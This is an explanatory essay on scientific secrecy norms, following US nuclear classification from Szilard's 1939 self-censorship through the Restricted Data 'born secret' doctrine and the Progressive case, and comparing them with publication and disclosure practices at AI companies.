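# Secrecy and openness norms from weapons laboratories to AI labs

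## What classification and open science ask of a researcher

Scientific secrecy is the withholding of research results from people who could otherwise check them and build on them. In the United States, its most elaborate form grew out of nuclear weapons work. It rests on classification, in which the government decides that only approved people may know certain information and sets penalties for disclosure. Since 1946, US law has had a separate category, Restricted Data, for information on nuclear weapons, the production of material for them, and nuclear energy.

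Companies that build artificial intelligence now also keep training methods, data and sometimes whole models secret, and some vet their researchers' papers. Writers on AI policy often compare this to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The comparison raises the question of whether AI companies took their norms from the weapons laboratories or developed similar habits on their own. It also raises the question of whether withholding a result slows its diffusion, meaning its spread from the first holder to others. These questions are separate, because a rule may or may not slow diffusion, wherever it came from.

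### The norm of open science

The best-known description of the open system is *The Normative Structure of Science*, by the American sociologist Merton (1942). Merton inferred the moral rules that bind scientists from what they wrote about their calling and from what made them indignant. He called one of these rules "communism", in the loose sense of common ownership. Under this rule, findings belong to the scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. Boyle's law is named after Boyle, for example, but his heirs have no say over who uses it.

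Recognition depends on publication, so in open science self-interest and duty both encourage researchers to share their results. Being first also matters for credit, which is why disputes over priority, such as Newton's with Leibniz over the calculus, recur throughout the history of science. Merton's example of someone violating the duty to share is Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished. Aldous Huxley admired his genius but found him "selfish and anti-social".

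Publication also lets other experts check a result. Merton thought fraud was rare in science. He doubted that scientists were more honest than other people, and thought the better explanation was that fellow experts could test whatever a scientist claimed. A researcher who withholds a result prevents other experts from testing it.

Merton was describing an ideal and knew of exceptions. Patents treat a discovery as private property, but some scientists took them out to keep their work available to the public. Later sociologists paired each of Merton's norms with a counternorm that scientists also follow. The counternorm to "communism" is secrecy. Mallick writes in *Counter Norms* that scientists protect their newest findings to secure priority, patents or applications. An academic who withholds a result until the paper is ready is one example. When the aim is priority, the secrecy normally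 ends in publication.

### The rules of a classified laboratory

At a weapons laboratory, research is secret by default. Manley was a physicist at Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs. In *Secret science* (1950), he told fellow scientists that considerable parts of biology, chemistry, mathematics, medicine, metallurgy and physics were now advancing "in a secrecy imposed by law".

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which is the government's formal approval. Even with a clearance, a person may see only what the job requires, a rule called need-to-know. In the Manhattan Project, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the rule limited both which information a person could have and how much of it. Applying need-to-know to a whole organization produces compartmentalization, in which each group knows only its own part of a project.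 Quist reports that compartmentalization significantly delayed the wartime work at least once, and allegedly came close to causing an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge.

For most government information, a small group of officials makes the original decision about what is secret, and a much larger group applies it to each new document. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) reports that 4,132 officials had the original power in 2001, when the government recorded 260,678 original classifications and 32,760,209 derivative ones, about 126 to one. The person who stamps a document has usually just matched its contents against earlier decisions, without judging the danger. Classification guides list those decisions by topic, with the level of secrecy each topic carries. Restricted Data is an exception under the Atomic Energy Act. By the doctrine known as "born secret", it is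 classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and without any official decision.

### One result in two systems

Suppose a physicist finds a faster way to compute how a shock wave travels through metal.

At a university, she writes up the method and posts a draft online, which establishes her priority. Referees send objections. She releases the code, and a group abroad runs it and finds that it fails at very high pressures. Both groups publish on the failure. If the method survives, people name it after her. She needs no permission for any of this, except from her co-authors and perhaps a patent office.

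Under the rules in Sinkula's (2018) *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a researcher needs a clearance and a need-to-know before she can work on a classified subject. Because secrets may arise in that subject, she must have her draft reviewed even if she is certain it contains none. UCOR's *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed* sets the same review rule for staff at another Energy Department contractor.

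The reviewer is a derivative classifier, usually a senior colleague with training in the relevant field and written authority over certain subjects. The researcher has to choose the right reviewer, since a fact that is harmless in one program may be secret in another, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified*. She cannot look up the answer herself because only derivative classifiers may hold the full guides.

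The classifier compares the draft with the guide, but three rules complicate the comparison. Two unclassified facts can be classified in combination, so her method and the name of the alloy she tested it on may each be harmless alone but not in the same paragraph. A large collection of unclassified facts can also become classified because of which facts it includes and how complete it is. Finally, her method may be classified even if the guide has no entry on it. In that case the question goes to the laboratory's classification office and, if necessary, to the Energy Department. In some subject areas, a development that fits no existing topic gets the highest protection until the department rules, whereas in open science its novelty would earn her credit.

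If the classifier marks the draft Secret Restricted Data, it can circulate among colleagues with the right clearance and a need to know. Far fewer people can check it than could check a published paper, and someone in another compartment may be working on the same problem without knowing about her work. If the draft is unclassified, the classification office must still examine it before she sends it to a journal, unless the laboratory has already designated its subject as unclassified. In this step, called prepublication review, the office can object or ask for changes before the paper is published. Her code goes through a separate procedure.

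She can dispute the outcome with the classifier and then the classification office, or go directly to the Energy Department, and the rules forbid retaliation. It is less certain how well these rules protect people in practice. Los Alamos cleared an article on nuclear weapons policy by James Doyle, a political scientist on its staff, but officials then said it contained classified information. Doyle later lost his job. Some observers saw this as retaliation, and the department agreed to review its classification standards for clarity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept to Review Classification Standards for Clarity* (2014).

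Delayed publication can reduce the credit that researchers lose to secrecy. In 1940 a committee of American scientists began to screen papers on nuclear fission and hold back the sensitive ones. Quist notes that the journals were to print those papers eventually under their original dates, so the authors would keep priority while other scientists waited for the results. The arrangement separates recognition and communication, two things Merton had treated as inseparable.

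### Four motives for withholding

Weapons laboratories withhold results because a hostile state might use them. National security now motivates some secrecy in AI too. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

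Preventing misuse is a different concern, since the feared user may be a fraudster or a propagandist. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, citing concerns about malicious applications. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) recount in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that some researchers supported the decision, while others thought it futile or suspected a publicity strategy.

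Companies can keep information secret for commercial advantage even when it isn't dangerous. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), trade secrecy has become the default legal protection for algorithms and source code, partly because copyright and patents protect them poorly.

Someone may also withhold a result to avoid a race, because they think publishing it would push every competitor to move faster. They may do so even if no one would misuse the result and they have no profit to protect. The same motive is behind *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which proposes that high-risk organizations submit research to an authority before publication, to support an agreement to stop AI capabilities from improving.

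All four can look the same from outside. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tightened its control over publishing papers. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes the new rules, which include a six-month embargo on certain papers and several approvals before a researcher may publish. A Los Alamos physicist would recognize the procedure, but its reported purpose was to keep a competitive edge, a motive drug companies share. So secrecy at an AI company does not by itself prove that the practice came from the weapons laboratories.

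Companies and governments keep secrets for different reasons, and the difference shows in what ends the secrecy. A trade secret loses its legal protection once the information is widely known, but classified information keeps its status even after a newspaper prints it. Energy Department policy forbids cleared staff to confirm or deny such information. The executive order that governs non-nuclear secrets also forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition, so a government classifier may not act on the most common corporate reason for secrecy.

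In real cases, commercial and security motives for secrecy overlap. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Those pages were both a commercial asset and a national security concern. Whittlestone and Ovadya also worry that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

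### People, rules and stories

Each way a norm could have passed from weapons laboratories to AI companies would leave a different kind of evidence.

Scientists and security officers who learned need-to-know in one job may impose it in the next, or merely stop finding it strange. Quist argues that peacetime controls later seemed less unacceptable to leading academics because so many of them had worked on the Manhattan Project. Showing that people brought such norms to AI companies would require career records of who moved, and interviews or observation showing that practice changed after they arrived. The career records alone would show only that they had the opportunity to influence practice.

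An institution can adopt another's secrecy rules without its members changing their habits. In August 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a new civilian body, adopted the Army's and Navy's procedures for classified information, choosing the stricter where they conflicted. Copied wording, contracts and legal duties are evidence of this kind of transfer. An AI company that takes on classified government work must follow such rules for that work, whatever its culture. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that "clearance-like" mechanisms could improve compartmentalization at AI companies generally, but a recommendation is weaker evidence of transfer than a rule in force.

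Stories are the hardest route to judge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) retells how the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues withheld fission results before the government asked them to, and offers the Atomic Energy Act as a "ready precedent" for controlling sensitive AI research. To show that such a story influenced a company, one would want evidence that decision-makers cited it before they decided, because later citations may only justify a decision made for other reasons.

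AI labs could have inherited their norms from other fields rather than by any of these three routes. Whittlestone and Ovadya drew mainly on biology and computer security when they considered publication norms for AI. Computer security has long had its own version of need-to-know, the principle of "least privilege", under which each program and user gets only the access the task requires. The best evidence of a nuclear inheritance is therefore its peculiar features, such as guides that list secret topics or rules against combining harmless facts, while locked doors and short access lists are weak evidence.

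### What an AI company can withhold

A company can decline to publish a paper or leave out the useful parts. Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Code and data are even easier to leave out. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few researchers released enough of either for others to replicate their work easily, often for practical and commercial reasons. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores large developers on what they disclose, found that they were least open about training data, as in earlier years. Of the 14 companies it covered, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing the final training run used. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.

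Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes the growing secrecy around these methods to commercial interests, and says that protecting them from theft has probably received less attention than protecting weights.

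Companies can hold back evaluation results too, which removes some of the outside scrutiny Merton relied on. Partial disclosure is also possible. The AI company Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, while the public got a redacted one. METR (2026) then published criticisms of the report's reasoning. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a graded set of such options. In one, a developer shares weights or test records only with vetted replicators. In another, it registers the restriction and the reason for it now, then releases the material when the risk has fallen.

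Finally, a company can keep an entire model for its own use. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected public release.

Algorithmic secrets and model weights differ in how a rival can get them. Galison describes a distinction that classifiers have drawn since 1945 between subjective secrets, such as the hour of a parachute drop, and objective ones, such as the number of neutrons a fissioning uranium atom emits. The hour is arbitrary, so an enemy can learn it only by being told or by stealing it. The neutron count is a fact of nature that anyone with enough effort and equipment can measure. Algorithmic secrets are mostly objective, because a rival who asks the right question may find the same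 method without any leak. A particular set of weights is closer to a subjective secret, because a rival can train a comparable model but would have to steal the file to get those exact weights.

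## From voluntary silence to Restricted Data, 1939–1954

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep secret the number of neutrons that a fissioning uranium atom emits, which Galison uses as an example of an objective secret. If each split atom releases enough neutrons to split at least one more, a chain reaction follows, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Laboratories in New York and Paris estimated the number within weeks, and Szilard's attempt failed. But American physicists set up their own censorship in 1940, the Army took over in 1942, and Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law in 1946.

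Historians know these steps mainly from letters, committee records and declassified official histories. Weart's account of the first step, *Scientists with a secret* (1976), draws on the physicists' papers and on interviews with several of them.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

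News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

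On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the French work on fission. In the letter, which survives in his papers, Szilard explained that fission might release neutrons and that this might lead to bombs, "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and that he would cable if they decided anything. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if neutrons did appear, but in the letter he had asked for nothing definite. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks and assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission does release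 neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had by then found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops entered what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, then pressed for secrecy. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, because the Americans could read Joliot's results while Joliot could not read theirs.

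On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish the date of discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists backed the plan, the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back its future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his own institute in Copenhagen to wait.

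Joliot refused to withhold publication. He and his colleagues first cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, since an American news service had already reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons. Szilard answered that these were delayed neutrons, a different and harmless kind. Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing immediately.

Joliot explained his refusal in a letter of 19 April. He understood Szilard's fears and accepted the principle of an agreement, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the subject. Other laboratories were already working on the question, and journals and newspapers had explained how much energy fission might yield. He gave these as his only reasons. According to Weart, his colleagues later remembered others. They feared that rivals would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise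 money for nuclear power. They also doubted a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. The letter is the earlier evidence, but Joliot was writing to a man he had just turned down and had cause to leave out rivalry and money.

Columbia then published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

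### The papers withheld in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, a member of the French team called the months before "a kind of collaboration by publication" with Fermi, and what followed "the secret phase". The United States was neutral, and its journals kept printing fission papers.

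Szilard turned to the committee the US government had set up to coordinate uranium research. He had noticed that secrecy was hardest on young physicists, who had no reputation yet, and he suggested a fund to supplement their salaries while they held back papers. The committee took no action. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

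Some physicists were already withholding results. In February Szilard had sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. They found that it absorbs very few, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons to keep the reaction going. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi "really lost his temper", as Szilard remembered it. But Fermi kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, also asked him to. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on using it as a moderator.

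In late May Louis Turner, at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper on uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Turner predicted that neutrons would turn it, in several steps, into a new element that could undergo fission. This was plutonium. Weart calls the paper "the prescription for the easiest route to building an atomic bomb". Szilard answered that his own paper was secret, which implied an official secrecy scheme that did not yet exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

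Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, later named neptunium. This was the first step on Turner's route to plutonium, but they had not realized that it had anything to do with bombs. British scientists protested, and Quist reports an official complaint through the British embassy. McMillan and Abelson had broken no rule, since until then the silence had depended on Szilard knowing which scientists to ask.

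### The Breit committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he sat on a committee of its research council, where he proposed that the council keep track of fission research. Some members were skeptical. In an American Institute of Physics interview, *Gregory Breit*, he recalled that one of them, Lee DuBridge, later told him "you were right, I was wrong". The council created a committee on publications, and Breit took charge of the committee's uranium group. Around the beginning of June he started writing to journal editors on his own initiative.

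Breit's committee screened fission papers while letting their authors keep priority. Breit mailed each paper to other physicists for comment. The committee cleared harmless papers for publication and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit thought the withheld papers might eventually appear as a book, with a note on their authors' public spirit. The reviewers worked in the same field as the authors. The government took no part, and an author who ignored the committee would have broken no law.

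Weart reports that within a few weeks the censorship of American fission research was total. The same idea had failed a year earlier, and the war explains much of the difference. As German troops overran France, the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The plan also didn't depend on foreign cooperation, because French and British physicists had already stopped publishing on fission. It required the cooperation of only a few editors, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal.

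In 1955 *Physics Today* printed a remark by Fermi that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started secrecy, and that Szilard was mostly responsible. Quist thinks Fermi may have been half joking but finds the remark accurate. The government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945) by the physicist Henry Smyth, counts Fermi among the foreign-born physicists behind the early restrictions. But the letters and recollections that Weart used show that Fermi resisted secrecy at nearly every step and gave in to his colleagues.

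### How consent became compulsion

The National Defense Research Committee, created in June 1940, had to persuade skeptical officers that academic scientists could keep secrets. Its members swore an oath of allegiance and required one from their staff. Chief investigators signed secrecy pledges, and key employees needed a clearance from the Army or the Navy. The committee also adopted compartmentalization. Quist concludes that leading civilian scientists imposed it before the Army did, to win the military's trust, though many Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the Army for it. The committee's secretary later wrote that compartmentalization had probably gone too far but had made the armed services more willing to share their own secrets. Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that he had worked under compartmentalization since November 1940, and that dealing with the Army directly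 was, if anything, preferable.

The Army took over the bomb project in June 1942. Under General Leslie Groves it vetted employees, put up fences and censored communications. It split up production blueprints so that nobody could learn too much from any one of them, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers to disguise their purpose. Groves later testified that he had not really dealt with security before this project. Quist infers that he enforced, and perhaps tightened, rules that the civilians had already made.

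The larger change was in what happened to people who disobeyed. According to the project's official history, now declassified, investigators traced leaks to their source, and an employee at fault usually received a reprimand, an explanation of how the Espionage Act might apply, and a warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports that from September 1943 investigators looked into more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information and took corrective action in more than 1,200 violations. It adds that most cases seem to have been accidental. In one 1943 case, several Protestant ministers in the South preached on the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

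The official history, which is the project's own account, nevertheless says that secrecy rested largely on patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. The number of cases cannot settle the question either, because it depends on how hard the investigators looked as well as on how much people talked. Some of the secret was out anyway. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told the Senate in 1945 that a year earlier every physicist in the country had known what the laboratory was doing.

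### Compartments and the colloquium

Groves wanted strict compartments at Los Alamos too, but Oppenheimer told him that technical progress depended on letting scientists talk freely across specialties. Oppenheimer won, according to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, and he set up a regular colloquium where research division leaders shared problems and suggestions. Few others had such freedom. Wellerstein guesses that about one percent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon. Groves counted seven members of Congress who had been told officially, and Harry Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president.

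Apart from any concern about spies, Groves used compartments to keep scientists focused. He testified in 1954 that if he had brought the leading scientists into the whole project, they would have kept "frittering from one thing to another" and neglected their own jobs. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later recalled saying in 1950 that such a project needed secrecy to keep others from interfering with its command.

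Scientists got around the rules. Szilard testified that colleagues from other sites came to his office and told him things he was not supposed to know, asking only that he not tell the Army who had told him. He also claimed that compartments had kept the Americans from realizing in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who had no compartments, reached that conclusion and passed it on in 1941. Szilard said that without the delay, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. He was arguing against the policy at the time, and no document can show when an open project would have finished. There is better evidence that compartments delayed the work somewhat, since the committee's own secretary wrote that more exchange would have saved time and manpower.

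### What the Smyth Report released

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published Smyth's history. It described how the project was organized, the basic methods of making bomb material and the physics of chain reactions, but left out how the bomb was built. More than 103,000 copies had sold by the end of 1946. Some physicists from the project learned from it what other compartments had done.

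Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, had written rules for what could go in. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, sets them out. A fact had to pass three tests, and there were two ways to pass each:

1. It was important for understanding the project, or likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from what was known plus the news that the project had succeeded.
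3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of fifteen people, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a good college laboratory.

The second test allowed for Hiroshima having revealed that a bomb was possible. The third was a rough rule that information was not worth hiding if fifteen people could discover it in a year.

Truman gave final approval for publication after the head of the British scientific team agreed, though many important people opposed it. According to Shapin, the official reasoning was that everything in the report was already common knowledge among specialists, bound to come out soon, or of no great use to a country that wanted a bomb. Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation, whether or not it helped them. The report also marked the limit of what people could safely say.

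### Declassification by guide

Everything else from the project was still secret, and in November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy for releasing it. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer and Lawrence, wrote that concealing scientific information could not make the country safer in the long term. They thought tight control made sense only if war was likely within five or ten years, and that even then it would badly weaken the country perhaps twenty years later.

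They still designed a system, sorting the project's topics into those to release immediately, those that might be released and those to keep secret. This list became the first declassification guide, dated 30 March 1946. The director of the organization that produced a document reviewed it first, followed by an expert called a Responsible Reviewer. If the two disagreed, a senior reviewer decided. If they agreed on release, a declassification officer made the final decision. Each reviewer received only the part of the guide for his own field, because the full list would have given an overall picture of the project.

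At first the Army read the guide rigidly and withheld any fact it did not list as unclassified. Scientists objected that the guide was meant to give broad guidance and leave the details to reviewers, and the Army gave way. Release was still slow. The wartime project had produced hundreds of thousands of documents, and the Army had declassified about 500 by the end of 1946. In 1947, under the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. In 1948 the Commission began to declassify whole subjects, including mathematics and much of physics and biology, but not work on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

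### Restricted Data and "born secret"

By 1946, the United States had replaced physicists' improvised secrecy arrangement with a permanent legal one. Wellerstein, in *Secrecy and the bomb* (2025), notes that key Manhattan Project physicists, including Szilard, Oppenheimer and Smyth, took part in the postwar debate over the "problem of secrecy". Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, traced the legal history in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

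The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, protected the free exchange of "basic scientific information" and let the government restrict only "related technical information". Nobody could find the line between them. One witness said that they "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The Secretary of War also warned that the Espionage Act did not stop private persons from passing on military information they had discovered themselves. McMahon's committee gave up the distinction, and renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". In its place the committee created Restricted Data. Congress kept the category when it replaced the Act in 1954, with some changes to the wording:

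| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | All data on their manufacture or use | Adds their design |
| Nuclear material | Production of "fissionable material" | Production of "special nuclear material", a term meant to include fuel for fusion, such as tritium |
| Energy | Use of the material to produce power | Use of the material to produce energy |
| Test for release | Publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security" | Publication would pose no "undue risk" to it |

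The new test for release mattered more than the new definition. Officials had found the 1946 test hard to meet because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The new "undue risk" test let them weigh the harm against the benefit of release, at a time when Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations.

Neither definition specifies who produced the data. This hardly mattered in 1946, because the Act gave the government a monopoly. The government owned essentially all the fissionable material and controlled the plants and the relevant patents, so nearly everyone with atomic data worked for it. That information was already secret, and only the Commission could decide to release it. Hewlett traces the idea of "born secret" to this arrangement. The Commission and its staff almost never used the phrase, but they worked on the assumption behind it.

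In 1947 the Attorney General wrote that Congress had apparently meant the law to cover private work outside the government monopoly, but that its wording left room for doubt. He suggested adding words such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission passed the letter to Congress, which did nothing. When *Scientific American* planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, the Commission asked for cuts. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

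During the 1950s the Commission mostly avoided the question of whether Restricted Data covered private research by tying companies to its rules through contracts and access permits. In 1960 several companies proposed their own research on the gas centrifuge, a machine that can enrich uranium for bombs. The Commission's 1961 rules covered such companies even if they did not want government data. By 1964 its staff had drafted a regulation that explicitly included in the definition information from people who had never worked on a government atomic project. Officials thus applied a definition written for a government monopoly to private research, though Congress had never clearly decided that they should. A 1980 law review article, reprinted in the same House report, argued that Congress had thought of Restricted Data as information that the government owned and controlled. The government did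 not take a publisher to court over Restricted Data until 1979, when it sued *The Progressive* magazine.

### What the archives leave out

Papers like these are good evidence of what people intended and what procedures they followed. Secrecy even helps historians, because secret offices have to keep their documents and many of these eventually reach public archives. The record still has gaps. Groves told the Senate that his security measures followed written instructions from President Roosevelt, but Quist, a specialist in classification history, could only wonder what those instructions contained. The Central Intelligence Agency also deleted parts of one volume of the project's official history before its release.

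The papers are much weaker evidence of the effects of withholding results. They show that a physicist held back a result and when, but not what a rival would have done with it. Weart says only that publishing the carbon figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and he could say that much only because German reports on carbon had survived. American files contain even less about the physicists who never learned of a withheld result and worked on something else.

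## "Born secret" in court and its application to AI models

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on government secrecy. His article explained in outline how a hydrogen bomb works, and in March 1979 a federal judge ordered the magazine not to print it. The case came closer than any other in the United States to settling whether the government can treat as secret something that a private person worked out alone.

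*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), by four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. The four were not neutral, since Morland had consulted two of them while writing and two of them later obtained clearances to help the defense.

### An article built from public sources

Morland had taken only a few science courses as an undergraduate. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing Energy Department officials and scientists. The magazine sent a draft to the Argonne group in February 1979. The group found some ideas that were new to them, several serious technical errors and no quantities. They thought that any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at the same ideas, and that a country starting from the article would still need a development program costing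 billions of dollars. They could not tell how closely Morland's diagrams matched a real weapon, because none of them had worked on one.

Most of the group saw no harm in publishing. But George Stanford told the managing editor, Sam Day, that the article might strip away some of the bomb's mystique and set off research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day wanted to strip the mystique away, arguing that it did not deter any government with the industry to build such a bomb and served instead to keep the public out of the debate.

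The government learned of the article from George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who had been given a copy by a graduate student. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print it. When the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Energy Department and told them. The department did not respond at once, and in early March the editors sent it the final version and asked it to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained secret data. On 8 March the government asked for an injunction, and the court issued a temporary order the next day.

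In court, government lawyers argued that the article was dangerous even though its science was public, because it set out "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Weapons laboratories apply the same rule to their staff, but employees accept it when they take the job and can ask a reviewer who holds the classification guide. Morland had not accepted the rule and could not see the guide.

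### Judge Warren's injunction

On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself manual but found that it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He saw no reason why readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren also had to deal with the rule against prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to go on printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the case before him was different for two reasons. The Pentagon Papers were history, while Morland was describing a weapon in current use. And Congress had passed no law that allowed an injunction against the newspapers, whereas the Atomic Energy Act lets the Attorney General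 seek one against anyone "about to" break it.

Warren then reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, while wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a nuclear war. This comparison favors the government whenever the harm the government describes is large enough, however unlikely publication is to cause it. The Argonne scientists' estimate of what a country would still need after reading the article bears directly on that likelihood.

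### How the case ended

The magazine appealed. While the appeals court was considering the case, Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, wrote a long letter to a senator with his own reconstruction. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small daily newspaper, printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. The order had lasted about half a year, and DeVolpi and colleagues call it the longest prior restraint in American history.

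The appeals court therefore never ruled on "born secret". Only one judge had considered it, at a preliminary stage, and his decision binds no other court. The lawsuit may also have revealed that Morland's diagrams were close to the truth. Four physicists had been unable to tell beforehand, but any reader could guess once the government had gone to court to suppress the diagrams.

### The Princeton student

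Three years earlier John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, had designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. Like Morland, he had a political purpose. He wanted to get the government to guard plutonium better by showing how easily a thief could turn it into a weapon. He called himself a below-average physics student and concluded that "almost any intelligent person" could do the same.

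Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified Phillips's work and made it illegal to distribute under the Atomic Energy Act. Under the born-secret doctrine, the government didn't need to classify his paper, since it would have been Restricted Data from the moment he wrote it. The secrecy covered only the design, so Phillips could publish a book about the episode in 1978. Its readers learned that a student could produce such a design, but not how to do it.

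### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

Morland and Phillips both combined published material into something new, as language models constantly do. Princeton researchers Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson think that, under the Act, a model's instructions for a nuclear weapon could be Restricted Data even if the model drew only on public sources. They think the weights of an open model, which anyone can download, might be Restricted Data too.

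The argument about outputs is plausible under the definition because the Act does not specify who must have produced the data. A court could decide that Congress had only human authors in mind, but the wording does not require that interpretation.

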